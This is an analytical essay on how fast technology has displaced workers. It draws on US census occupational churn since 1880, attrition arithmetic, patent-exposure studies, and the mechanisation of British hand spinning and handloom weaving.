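# Gradual or abrupt? How economists have tested the claim that technology displaces workers slowly

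## The claim that displacement is slow, and how speed is measured

Technological displacement is the loss of paid work in a task or occupation because a technology now does it. Employers may lay workers off, or they may keep their current workers and stop hiring, in which case the people who lose out are those who would have been hired later. People have long feared displacement. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson created a national commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support American workers through the expected upheaval. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) point out in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* that the upheaval did not arrive, and that a larger share of Americans has a job now than did then.

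Many economists conclude that displacement is real but slow. Deming and colleagues make a strong version of this claim, arguing that breakthroughs can be sudden, but people adopt the new technology gradually and the labour market takes decades to change. Their main evidence is a census series of American occupations since 1880. They apply this lesson to AI, writing that if it does disrupt the labour market, "its impact will unfold over many decades". They also list some recent signs of faster change, so the paper's conclusion is less firm than that sentence suggests.

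The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics takes much the same position in *Employment Projections* (2026). The agency writes that technology affects occupations but that the changes "tend to be gradual, not sudden", because an occupation combines many tasks and employers need time to work out how to use a new tool. The agency's projections can't serve as evidence for this, though, because it makes them by carrying historical relationships forward, which assumes that technology will keep advancing at its past pace. The Bureau warns that this method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster.

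The claim is mainly about general-purpose technologies. Deming and colleagues use the economist Timothy Bresnahan's definition of these as technologies that are widely used, can keep improving, and make further inventions possible across many applications. Steam power, electricity and computing qualify, but genome sequencing does not because it mostly affects a few sectors.

### Four speeds

"Slow" can describe four intervals: from invention to adoption, from adoption to fewer jobs, from fewer jobs to harm for individual workers, and from harm to recovery. One can be long while another is short. The usual evidence for gradual displacement covers adoption and national job totals, so it doesn't show what happened to individual workers.

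Economists call the time between a technology's first availability and its use by a given share of firms or workers the adoption lag. Inventors built steam-powered threshing machines in the early 1800s, but farmers began using them only in the 1860s, and their spread took another half-century. Twenty years after Edison's 1879 light bulb, 3 percent of American homes had electric light. The length of a lag depends heavily on the starting date chosen. In *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, an essay in the newsletter Forked Lightning, Deming measures electricity's lag up to the early 1920s, when electricity drove about half of factory capacity. He gets 90 years counting from Michael Faraday's work of 1832, or 40 counting from the light bulb. But electricity still supplied only about 5 percent of factories' energy in 1899, so most of the changeover took little more than two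 decades, which is the relevant lag for the people working in those factories. The same essay cites a study by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who found that lags averaged about 45 years across 166 countries and tended to shorten.

Adopting a technology does not necessarily cut jobs, at least not for a long time. Software has taken over many of bookkeeping clerks' tasks, but the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, still counts 1.6 million of them in 2024. The effect on jobs depends largely on whether customers want more of the product as they get richer. Deming and colleagues expect that they will want more health care and education, but people need only so much food, so mechanisation shrank farm employment.

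Deming and colleagues give retail sales as an example of a quicker fall. These jobs held steady at around 7.5 percent of American employment from 2003 to 2013, then dropped to 5.7 percent by 2023, a decline of about a quarter that they tentatively attribute to online retail. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000, or roughly a tenth by their figures. The share fell much more because the rest of the economy was adding jobs. An occupation's share can fall even when it loses no workers, so share is a poor guide to how many people had to leave.

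How soon a shrinking occupation hurts people depends on whether the loss falls on incumbents, who already work in it when the technology arrives, or on entrants, who would have joined it later. If employers shrink the occupation only by leaving vacancies unfilled, incumbents may notice little while entrants have to look for other work. Official statistics measure only part of this loss. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their position or shift no longer existed. That definition includes job losses from recessions and foreign competition as well as technology, and it excludes hiring that never happened.

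The same survey does show how suddenly a worker can lose a job. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million workers lost jobs they had held for at least three years. About a third lost them because their employer closed or moved, and only about 45 percent of the 3.3 million had written notice in advance. The national trend can be smooth even when individual losses are sudden. Levy Yeyati (2026) notes in *Too fast to adjust* that adoption may happen in bursts inside each firm even where the aggregate follows a steady curve.

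Recovery can take much longer than the job loss itself. By January 2026, between one month and three years after losing their jobs, 66.1 percent of those long-tenured workers were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were out of the labour force. Among people aged 55 to 64, 57.3 percent were working again. The Bureau found that about 49 percent of those who had gone from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

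Much of the research on AI and jobs measures exposure instead of any of these intervals. An exposure score ranks an occupation by how many of its tasks a technology could do, or by how much people already use the technology for them. It can identify occupations worth watching, but not when they will lose jobs. In August 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics used both kinds of data to sort occupations into four broad groups in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The trade publication TechInformed reports that three of the five sources are theoretical and two record actual use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft Copilot. Customer service representatives are in the highest group, yet the bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that their number will fall by only 5.3 percent between 2025 and 2035.

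### The S-curve and the peak yearly loss

Adoption usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end. The standard equation for it is the logistic, which Levy Yeyati uses. Let *a* be the share of eventual adoption that has already taken place, running from 0 to 1, and let *k* be the diffusion rate. Then adoption grows each year by roughly

*k* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

Growth is slow early on because few have adopted, and slow late because few remain to convert. The product *a* × (1 − *a*) is largest when *a* is one half, where it equals one quarter. So if the technology eventually automates a share *i* of all jobs, and jobs disappear in step with adoption, the worst year brings a loss of

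*i* × *k* / 4

as a share of the workforce. Solving the same equation for the time between 10 and 90 percent of eventual adoption gives 4.39/*k* years.

Suppose a technology eventually automates 30 percent of jobs. If the spread from 10 to 90 percent of that total takes 40 years, *k* is about 0.11 and the peak loss is about 0.8 percent of the workforce a year. If it takes 10 years, *k* is about 0.44 and the peak loss is about 3.3 percent a year, although the total is the same.

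American employment stood at about 170 million in 2025, so these peaks would mean roughly 1.4 million and 5.6 million jobs lost a year. From 2023 to 2025, 7.4 million Americans lost jobs by the official definition, counting workers of every tenure, or about 2.5 million a year. If every lost job meant a layoff, the 40-year spread would at its peak add a little over half to that annual number, and the 10-year spread would more than triple it.

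Levy Yeyati built a model to test whether the speed of automation matters when the total is fixed. In the model, 35 percent of work is eventually automated, over either 14.6 years (*k* = 0.30) or 4.4 years (*k* = 1). Displaced workers have to pass through a retraining system with limited room. When they arrive faster, the queue lengthens, each worker waits longer, and more give up. The share who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent in the slower case to 26 percent in the faster one.

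The 8 percent is a benchmark from survey data on displaced workers, and Levy Yeyati fitted the model to it. The 26 percent is a model result that depends heavily on the assumed retraining capacity. With half as much capacity, the two figures become 24 and 45 percent. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means the four speeds aren't independent, because fast adoption can slow recovery.

### Attrition as a yardstick

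Workers regularly retire, quit or move on to other work. This attrition lets an occupation shrink without layoffs, so even a yearly loss of 3 percent may not require any. The decline becomes abrupt for current workers when jobs disappear faster than workers leave.

An occupation that loses 4 percent of its workers a year to retirement and quits (again an illustrative number) has to contract by 2.2 percent a year to shrink by 20 percent in a decade. Employers can manage that without layoffs by filling slightly fewer than half of the vacancies. To halve in five years, the occupation has to contract by 13 percent a year, and even a complete hiring freeze would account for only 4 of those 13 percentage points. The slower decline still hurts entrants, who find 1.8 openings a year for every 100 jobs instead of the 4 that a stable occupation would offer.

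Actual attrition rates are hard to measure. Wolf and Lockard (2018), in *Occupational separations*, explain why the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its method. The old method compared the size of each age group in an occupation at two dates five years apart, so a group with 100 leavers and 50 joiners looked the same as one with 200 leavers and 150 joiners. By that method, occupations needed to replace an average of 23.5 percent of their workers per decade, or a little over 2 percent a year. Wolf and Lockard consider this unrealistically low, since it implies that the average worker spends about 42 years in one occupation. The newer method counts everyone who leaves the labour force for a substantial period or transfers to a different broad group of occupations.

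The newer count can be far higher. For bookkeeping clerks, the Bureau projects a loss of 94,300 jobs between 2024 and 2034, but also about 170,000 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. Those openings, plus the roughly 9,400 jobs that disappear each year, imply that about 11 percent of clerks leave annually. At that rate, a five-year hiring freeze would cut the occupation by 44 percent with no layoffs, close to the halving that looked impossible at 4 percent. Although 4 percent is a cautious yardstick, 11 percent is probably too generous, because the method does not separate people who chose to leave from people who lost their jobs and found work in another field, and because clerks may quit less readily if similar jobs are disappearing too.

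The table shows some of the Bureau's projected declines for 2025 to 2035 alongside the two illustrations. The yearly rates are compound rates calculated from the ten-year totals.

| Occupation or illustration | Total fall | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 6.0% | 10 years | 0.6% |
| Bank tellers | 13.2% | 10 years | 1.4% |
| Illustration: gradual decline | 20% | 10 years | 2.2% |
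| Data entry keyers | 25.5% | 10 years | 2.9% |
| Word processors and typists | 34.4% | 10 years | 4.1% |
| Illustration: abrupt decline | 50% | 5 years | 13% |

Only typists pass 4 percent, and about 40,000 of them remain. But these projections assume that technology will keep its historical pace, so the table illustrates the gradual view and can't confirm it.

A technology that spreads slowly can still displace workers quickly if the losses are concentrated in one occupation. Suppose a technology spreads over 40 years, as in the slower example above, but eventually takes over one occupation completely. On the logistic curve, the yearly loss as a share of the workers still in that occupation is *k* × *a*. It rises from about 1 percent when adoption is at 10 percent to about 10 percent when adoption is at 90 percent, passing the 4 percent yardstick a little over a third of the way through.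 If the occupation is small, these losses would barely show up in national figures.

### The choice of cases

A fair test needs cases with different outcomes and records detailed enough to distinguish the four speeds. Researchers can measure the national pace with the American census, which covers every occupation. Hand spinners, handloom weavers, farm workers and telephone operators all lost work to machines at very different rates, and researchers can follow some of these groups through individual towns or careers. Computers are a more recent case, and generative AI is still under way. Most of these cases are occupations that did lose jobs, so they are much better evidence of how fast displacement happens once it starts than of how often a new technology causes it.

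## American occupations since 1880

Deming and colleagues based their case for slow displacement on the share of Americans who worked in each kind of job. For 1880 to 2000 they used the census, leaving out 1890. For 2001 to 2022 they used the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey with similar questions, and they used a monthly survey to extend some results to April 2024. They included only people aged 18 to 64 and left out the armed forces.

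The Census Bureau has revised its list of occupations many times, so a job title from 1880 may have no modern counterpart. Deming and colleagues linked three conversion tables and sorted every job into 20 broad groups, such as farming, sales and transportation. They compared shares of employment rather than numbers of jobs because the size and make-up of the labour force changed so much over the period.

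### Churn and the dissimilarity index

To measure how much the mix of jobs changed, Deming and colleagues take each group's share of employment at the start and end of a decade, find the difference, and ignore whether it was a rise or a fall. Occupational churn is the sum of these differences:

churn = |change in share of group 1| + |change in share of group 2| + … + |change in share of group 20|

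Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent. Together these changes add 3.1 percentage points to churn, 1.7 from sales and 1.4 from business.

Because shares add up to 100 percent, total gains equal total losses, and churn counts every shift twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. Half of churn is the dissimilarity index, the smallest share of workers who would have to change occupation to turn the first mix into the second. Sales lost 1.7 points and business gained 1.4. If a third group had gained the other 0.3 points and nothing else had changed, churn would have been 3.4 points and the dissimilarity index 1.7, because moving 1.7 of every 100 workers from sales to the other two groups would have been enough.

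Churn is larger than the share of workers who must have changed occupations. Deming and colleagues imagine an economy with 100 occupations, half with 0.5 percent of workers each and half with 1.5 percent, in which the two halves then swap shares. Churn comes to 100 points, but the dissimilarity index is 50, which means half the workforce could have stayed in the same occupation.

### Volatile and calm decades

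By this measure, the most volatile period was 1940 to 1970. Farming lost more than 13 points of employment share, and transportation fell from 15 to 8 percent as railways gave way to cars. Construction, repair, professional and office jobs grew. The losses in farming and transportation alone total at least 20 points, so at least a fifth of workers would have had to change groups to turn the 1940 mix into the 1970 mix. That averages about 0.7 percent of the workforce a year over the thirty years.

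Deming and colleagues also find more occupational change from 1880 to 1900 than in any decade of the computer era, though they point out that missing data for 1890 mean they are comparing twenty years of change with ten. Occupations changed least from 1990 to 2017.

The pace then seems to have picked up. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was among the lowest since the 1880s, but churn from 2010 to 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s. The second window is three years longer, which makes the comparison with ordinary decades slightly unfair. Still, churn over a long interval cannot exceed the sum of the churn in its parts, so churn between 2019 and 2022 must have been at least the difference between the two figures.

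Some of the shifts began before the pandemic. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, while low-paid service work stopped growing in the early 2010s. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace will last. Generative AI can explain little of that pace, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. A later section applies the same index to the years since then.

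### A series from 1850

In *False Alarmism* (2017), Robert Atkinson and John Wu had already found a long decline in churn. Their publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is a think tank that argues for faster innovation. Their series runs from 1850 to 2015 and uses detailed census occupations instead of 20 groups. With the 1950 census occupation list, churn was above 50 percent in the 1850s and 1860s, above 25 percent in each decade from 1920 to 1980, around 20 percent in the 1980s and 1990s, and 14 percent in the 2000s.

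These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Deming and colleagues. If an occupation grew by 4 percent while total employment grew by 10 percent, ITIF counts the shortfall, 6 percent of the occupation's original jobs, as churn. It then adds up the shortfalls and excesses and divides by total jobs at the start of the decade. With *g* as the growth of total employment, this works out as

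ITIF's churn = (1 + *g*) × churn in shares

The nineteenth-century labour force grew by more than 40 percent a decade, so ITIF's early figures are at least 1.4 times as high as they would be if churn were measured in shares of employment. Measured that way, its 60 percent for the 1850s falls to about 43 percent or less. That is still high, but part of the long decline in ITIF's series comes from slower workforce growth.

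ITIF's claim that churn had reached a historic low by 2015 also needs some care, because its last figure covers only five years. Measured with a more modern occupation list, churn peaked at 46 percent in the 1960s, fell to 18 percent in the 2000s, and was 10 percent from 2010 to 2015. At the same pace, churn over the full decade could have reached 20 percent, slightly more than in the 2000s. Both series show high churn in the middle of the twentieth century and low churn at the start of the twenty-first. They agree less on 1880 to 1900, when ITIF finds churn of 22 percent, hardly more than in the 1980s.

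ITIF's most useful figures on displacement are for jobs lost in occupations that shrank in absolute numbers. These losses peaked in the 1940s, at almost 9 percent of all jobs. They averaged 5.9 percent a decade over the twentieth century and were 4.1 percent in the 2000s. Even in the 1940s, the losses averaged less than 1 percent of jobs a year, well below the 4 percent that the previous section used as a cautious estimate of attrition. Retirements and quits could have covered the losses nationally, but the losses were concentrated in particular occupations.

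### Was the decline of farming steady?

The largest of these declines was in farming, and Deming and colleagues call it steady. Farmers and farm labourers made up more than 40 percent of workers in 1880 and about 3 percent in 1970. The paper describes this in one place as a fall of 4 percentage points a decade and in another as a fall of 20 to 25 percent a decade. The table shows how much these two paths differ over ninety years, starting from exactly 40 percent and ending at 3.

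| Decade | Constant loss in points: share | Fall in percent | Constant loss in percent: share | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–1890 | 40.0 → 35.9 | 10% | 40.0 → 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 1920–1930 | 23.6 → 19.4 | 17% | 12.7 → 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 1960–1970 | 7.1 → 3.0 | 58% | 4.0 → 3.0 | 1.0 |

The paper's figures for shorter periods fit a constant loss in percentage points better than a constant loss in percent. Farming lost nearly 8 points between 1880 and 1900 and more than 13 between 1940 and 1970. It would have lost 8 and 12 points if it had declined by the same number of points each year, and 17.5 and 4 if it had declined by the same percentage each year. The decline was therefore steady as a share of the whole economy, but relative to farming itself it sped up from about 11 percent a decade before 1900 to about 43 percent a decade after 1940, or from 1.1 to 5.4 percent a year.

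These are falls in the share of employment, not in the number of jobs. ITIF found that the number of farm workers grew by 14 percent between 1880 and 1900, while their share fell because the rest of the economy grew faster. The number began to fall only after 1900. Between 1940 and 1970 it fell more slowly than the share. If total employment grew by 1.3 percent a year, its average between 1910 and 2000, the number of farm workers fell by roughly 4 percent a year over those three decades. Retirements and quits could only just have covered a decline that fast, and only if hardly anyone new took up farm work. Tractors and other machines, the subject of a later section, were one of several causes of the decline.

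The gap between the fall in employment share and the fall in jobs is wider for retail sales. The occupation's share fell by about a quarter between 2013 and 2023, or 2.7 percent a year. Total employment grew by 14.5 percent, or a little over 19 million jobs, so it must have started at about 131 million, including about 9.8 million in retail sales. The loss of 850,000 retail sales jobs was therefore just under 1 percent a year. The paper's figures are not quite consistent, since the two shares and total growth imply a ten-year loss of 13 percent instead of 9. One passage places most of the decline after 2018, which would roughly double the yearly pace, but attrition could still have covered it. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million, many of them in online retailers' warehouses.

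### What churn leaves out

Churn misses any change inside a group. When a truck-driving job replaces a railway job, transportation keeps its share and churn is zero, although the railway worker may not get the new job. Merging occupations into broader groups can only lower churn, because rises and falls within a group cancel out. Churn can also miss new kinds of work when researchers use an old list of occupations, because they have to fit the new jobs into existing categories.

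An occupation can collapse in a calm decade. According to ITIF, the number of American travel agents fell from 180,000 around 2000 to just over 90,000 in 2015, after online booking took over much of their work. The number was even lower in 2010, so about half the jobs or more disappeared within ten years. That is a loss of nearly 7 percent a year, well above the 4 percent yardstick, in a decade that both series rank among the calmest. The lost jobs amounted to less than 0.1 percent of American employment.

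Larger occupations can also shrink a great deal without adding much to churn. Deming and colleagues estimate that secretaries, typists and other front-office staff fell from 5.8 percent of jobs in 1990 to 2.2 percent in 2024. Their share dropped by more than 60 percent, but the decline was only about one percentage point of all jobs per decade.

Measures based on census data can also miss changes within a decade. ITIF acknowledges that if an occupation loses jobs and regains them before the next census, its measure shows no change, however hard the slump was on the workers. The measures also leave out geography. Deming and colleagues note that the move out of farming required mass migration, since most other jobs were in cities, but the measures count a farm labourer who moved from Mississippi to Chicago the same as a shop assistant who took an office job across the street.

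Churn is also a net measure, and gross job flows are much larger. ITIF reports that closing and shrinking workplaces shed 5.7 percent of jobs in a typical quarter of 2015, down from about 7.5 percent in the late 1990s. The share of jobs lost in three months was thus more than half as large as the change in the occupational mix over five years. Most of those losses had little to do with the decline of an occupation, since other workplaces were hiring people for similar work. Still, individual workers can lose their jobs even when the occupational mix is stable.

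The measure can also overstate displacement, because growth raises churn as much as decline does. Much of the churn of the 1960s came from expansion: by ITIF's count, the economy added 885,000 janitors, 700,000 nursing aides and, as the baby boomers reached high school, 600,000 secondary-school teachers. Settlers opening farms in the West added to churn in the 1850s. Occupations can also shrink for reasons other than technology. The number of private household workers fell by 452,000 in the 1940s partly because war factories needed them.

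### One occupation in 270

A more direct test of whether technology wipes out whole occupations is to count the ones that vanished. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance was largely due to automation. Machines took over many tasks during those sixty years, but almost always only some of the tasks in any one occupation. Bessen stresses that partial automation need not reduce employment, because cheaper output can bring in more customers.

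The count, usually quoted as one in 270, covers only occupations whose tasks were taken over by machines, not every occupation that technology destroyed. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that another 32 occupations disappeared for lack of demand and five because their technology became obsolete. Bessen puts telegraph operators in the obsolete group because people stopped sending telegrams and no machine took over the operators' tasks one by one. The operators still lost their work to another technology for carrying messages. Even so, at most a handful of the 271 occupations disappeared this way.

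A more serious limit is that an occupation counts as surviving even if it loses nine tenths of its workers. The count also misses jobs too minor to have their own census category. ITIF gives the example of bowling pinsetting, a job held by tens of thousands of young men and boys until an automatic machine replaced them after the 1940s. Counting which occupations survived sixty years also doesn't measure how quickly jobs disappeared. Otis developed a self-service elevator in the 1920s, yet the number of elevator operators kept rising and reached 114,473 in 1950. By 1990 it was essentially zero.

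### Linking the shifts to patents

None of these figures measures how much of the change technology caused. ITIF tried to estimate this by judging whether an innovation explained each occupation's rise or fall. It concluded that technology had directly eliminated more jobs than it created in every decade since 1850. But the judgements involve a lot of guesswork. For the 2000s, for example, ITIF simply assumed that trade caused half of the losses in manufacturing occupations.

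In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) replaced this judgement with a measure based on patents. They had a language model with web search describe the tasks of each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about 14 tasks per occupation. They then converted these descriptions, along with summaries of patents, into numerical vectors and compared them. A task counts as exposed to a patent if the two texts are more similar than 95 percent of the pairs from around that time. Its exposure score is the share of the period's new patents to which it is exposed.

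For each occupation, Liu and colleagues calculate the average exposure of its tasks and how unevenly exposure is spread among them. The unevenness matters because a worker who loses one task to a machine can spend more time on the others, unless they are all exposed too. Telephone operators were in that position when automatic switching arrived.

The results fit this reasoning. Employment grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over the following decade in occupations whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher. Growth was 6 to 7 points higher for each standard deviation by which exposure was more concentrated in a few tasks. Inventors might have been responding to conditions in the labour market, so Liu and colleagues also predicted patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, and got similar results.

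A gap of 11 to 13 points over a decade is a little over 1 percent a year, which supports the gradual view for a typical exposed occupation. The delay also supports it. When Liu and colleagues followed employment for longer, the estimated effect of a decade's patents kept growing for about fifty years, although the estimates become imprecise because few observations cover such long periods.

Technology accounts for a sizeable part, but not all, of the change in the mix of jobs. Between 1910 and 2020, employment grew about 3 percentage points a year faster in the most educated fifth of occupations than in the least educated fifth, and the patent measure explains about a third of that gap. It explains about half of the shift from middle-skill manual jobs to low-skill services, and 43 percent of the shift from those manual jobs to high-skill work. The link between exposure and employment was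 strongest from 1910 to 1940, before churn peaked. The lag may explain some of this mismatch in timing, but so may the war, migration and other forces that reshaped employment after 1940.

The method has weaknesses. For 1880 to 1920, Liu and colleagues find almost no relationship between exposure and jobs, perhaps because the census classified occupations poorly, or because new machines and railways created as much demand for labour as they removed. They could check the model's task descriptions against official ones only from 1940 onwards. Patent dates also show when a technology was invented rather than when employers adopted it. Because the study compares occupations with each other, it can show that one grew more slowly than another but not how many jobs technology removed in total.

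Liu and colleagues' most important finding for this question is that both entry into exposed occupations and the number of incumbents fell, with the largest effect among the oldest workers. If these occupations had shrunk mainly because young people stayed away, incumbents would have been largely safe. The study followed age groups from one census to the next, for example comparing the number of 26- to 45-year-olds in an occupation with the number of 36- to 55-year-olds ten years later. Liu and colleagues suggest that older workers had more skills tied to the technology being replaced. The census doesn't follow individuals, however, so these figures don't show whether workers lost their jobs, retired early or left for better work.

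## Hand spinners and handloom weavers in Britain

Before factories, spinners twisted fibres of wool, cotton or flax into yarn, and weavers turned the yarn into cloth on handlooms. William Radcliffe, in *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828), recalled that in poorer families in the cotton trade, men worked the loom while women and boys prepared and spun the fibre.

Machines began to take over spinning around 1770 and weaving several decades later. Hand spinning eventually disappeared almost everywhere. Handloom weavers first had a boom, and many then kept weaving for years as their pay fell, so dating the harm by the number of weavers would put it too late.

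### How many people spun

Nobody counted Britain's hand spinners. The 1841 census was the first to record individual occupations in detail, and the four before it sorted workers only into broad groups such as agriculture and trade. All earlier totals are therefore estimates, and those for spinning are especially uncertain because most spinners were women who fitted the work around farm labour and other jobs.

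Benjamin Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that Britain had about 700,000 hand spinners around 1770, or 8 percent of the population. His earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that spinning employed up to 20 percent of women and children. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, by Humphries and Schneider, cites a different calculation of between 1.18 and 1.38 million spinners in the 1770s.

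The estimates differ so much partly because historians have to work backwards from the amount of fibre:

number of spinners = fibre spun in a year ÷ fibre one spinner could spin in a year

Many historians assumed that a woman could spin about a pound a day, or six pounds in a working week. Humphries and Schneider checked this against the account books of workhouses, spinning schools and a cloth merchant in Essex. One of the merchant's regular spinners, Widow Watson, delivered 63 pounds of yarn in 32 weeks, or about two pounds a week. Humphries and Schneider chose an estimate of 2.5 pounds a week for wool. At that rate, spinning the same amount of yarn took 2.4 times as many full-time spinners as the old assumption implied.

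Even the figures for a single town can differ threefold. The economic historian Robert Allen's assumptions imply 16,000 spinners for the blanket makers of Witney in Oxfordshire. *Wages at the Wheel*, Humphries and Schneider's (2019) reply to Allen, cites a local history that puts everyone who depended on the industry, including part-time and seasonal workers, at closer to 5,000.

### How quickly the work went

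Schneider estimates that output per worker in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. The first machines were hand-driven, but factories soon ran them on water power and later on steam. Cotton spinning was mechanised first because cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine, and wool and flax followed. Workers were already destroying machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced labour.

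The pace varied greatly by region. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, new spinning machines were in general use in Lancashire and Yorkshire before 1789, while people in Norfolk were still trying to improve spinning by the most primitive method. Hand spinning could therefore have lasted much longer as a job in Norfolk than in Lancashire.

To trace the loss across the country, Schneider collected more than 200 written sources describing the work available to women. The writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and reported spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor covered fewer places and found only a handful where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a royal commission published parishes' answers to questions about poverty. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied about women's work, 34 percent reported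 that it was scarce or irregular, and another 14 percent reported none.

Schneider also compared places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 survey. Around 1770, only one of these places had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40 percent had spinning. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women. This comparison is more convincing than the national percentages because it follows the same places. It can't separate the effect of losing spinning from other changes over those sixty years, such as falling demand for farm labour in arable areas. Still, respondents from several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

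The working paper dates the first harm to the 1780s. If hand spinning shrank by 90 percent between 1780 and 1830, it lost about 4.5 percent of its workers a year. If most of the loss took only thirty years, the rate was about 7.4 percent. Both rates are above the 4 percent yardstick for attrition, the slower one only slightly. They are illustrations, because no one knows how many women were still spinning in any given year.

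The harm also outlasted the original spinners. A woman who was 20 in 1770 would have been 84 in 1834, so most of the women without work in the later survey had never lived through the best years of hand spinning. They entered the labour market after their mothers' or grandmothers' occupation had disappeared. Gradual attrition would not have helped them unless other work had replaced spinning.

### What replaced hand spinning

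Factories created far fewer jobs than hand spinning had provided. In the 1851 census, less than 1 percent of the population worked directly with the new spinning technologies, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 percent of the population would have needed other work. That figure compares shares of the population eighty years apart, so it doesn't mean 7.5 percent of people lost a job. But the absolute number of spinning jobs also fell sharply. Britain had about 21 million people in 1851, so factory spinning employed at most about 210,000, compared with perhaps 700,000 hand spinners when the population was much smaller.

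Humphries and Schneider found that factory wages in the 1790s were probably about twice what hand spinners usually earned, but most hand spinners lived too far away to take the new jobs. The early mills stood beside fast rivers in places such as the Peak District, and they had jobs for many women and children but few men, so a whole family could rarely move there for work. Some mill owners recruited orphans from parish workhouses instead. In a 1790s account reproduced by Fordham University, the owner of one spinning factory told a visitor that many parents objected to sending their daughters, but that poverty and the lack of other work left him with no shortage of girls.

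The mule, a spinning machine introduced in 1780, also shifted the work from women to men. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024), a study of an early cotton manufacturer's records, attributes this mainly to the strength needed to work the machine by hand.

Lace-making and straw-plaiting grew in a few areas and gave women other work, but in other areas women remained unemployed, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette. Families that had relied on a spinner's earnings became more dependent on men's wages, which had not risen enough to make up for the lost income, and many turned to parish relief.

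### What spinners earned

Historians agree less about spinners' pay than about the loss of their work. Allen (2020) defends the view that high wages in Britain gave inventors a reason to build spinning machines. Humphries and Schneider reproduce a series from his website in which spinners earned 8 pence a day in 1750, 12 pence in the early 1770s and 5 pence by about 1800. They argue that the higher figures come from exaggerated accounts by pamphleteers and travellers, and that most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day.

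Their own averages are below. The third column compares spinners' pay with what women earned in other casual work.

| Decade | Spinners' daily pay (pence) | Share of women's casual daily pay | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750s | 3.68 | 58% | 703 |
| 1760s | 3.19 | 49% | 26 |
| 1770s | 4.47 | 72% | 60 |
| 1780s | 3.21 | 50% | 201 |
| 1790s | 3.92 | 52% | 228 |
| 1800s | 3.66 | 45% | 77 |
| 1810s | 3.37 | 35% | 8 |

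The drop in spinners' pay in the 1780s is partly due to which records survive. That decade's average includes 82 observations from the East Midlands, a region with a Lincolnshire spinning school whose pupils were all children. Without these observations, the average would be about 4.3 pence. The later decline relative to other women is harder to dismiss, because women's casual pay rose by nearly a third between the 1770s and the 1800s while spinners' pay fell by 18 percent. The figure for the 1810s is based on too few observations to be given much weight.

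In his first reply, *Spinning their wheels*, Allen objects that Humphries and Schneider don't know how many hours the spinners worked, and that their output figures come mainly from schools and charities. He argues that many women spun only part of the time, so their hourly wage could have been high even though their daily earnings were low. Humphries and Schneider answer that merchants paid by the pound of yarn and had no reason to care how many hours it took. They also point out that Allen dropped the 12-pence peak from his later figures without explanation.

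Humphries and Schneider's point about payment by the pound is a strong explanation of why people built the machines. Allen's objection still matters for living standards, because nobody can calculate a spinner's yearly income without knowing how many days she worked. The dispute matters less for the timing of the harm. Even without the disputed peak, Allen's series falls from 8 pence to 5 by about 1800, and Humphries and Schneider's falls by less from a lower level. In both series, women who still had spinning work earned less than before.

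### Why cheap yarn created work for weavers

According to Burnette, it could take as many as ten spinners to supply one handloom weaver. Spinning machines removed this bottleneck by making yarn cheap and plentiful. This lowered the cost of cloth, and customers bought more of it. People still wove all of it by hand, so manufacturers needed more weavers and had to pay them more. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, attributes the growth of handloom weaving to the increase in yarn in the 1780s and calls the 1790s, when weavers' earnings rose, their "golden age".

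These high earnings helped to end the boom. A power loom was worth using only if it could weave a piece of cloth for less than a handloom weaver charged. If an early, inefficient model could weave a piece for 5 shillings, for example, manufacturers would buy it when weavers charged 6 shillings but not when they charged 4. Allen argues that weavers' high pay in the 1790s made crude power looms profitable, when they would otherwise have needed years of further development.

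Once the machines were in use, every improvement put more pressure on handloom weavers' pay. Let *c* be the cost of weaving one piece of cloth by power loom, including the attendant's wages, and let *q* be the number of pieces a handloom weaver could finish in a week. If both made the same cloth, then

weekly earnings of a handloom weaver ≤ *c* × *q*

A manufacturer with no power looms faced the same ceiling, because competitors who had them set the price of the cloth. For a weaver who made four pieces a week, a fall in *c* from 4 shillings to 2 would lower the ceiling from 16 shillings to 8. If power-loom costs fell by 5 percent a year, the ceiling would halve in about fourteen years, even if every weaver kept working.

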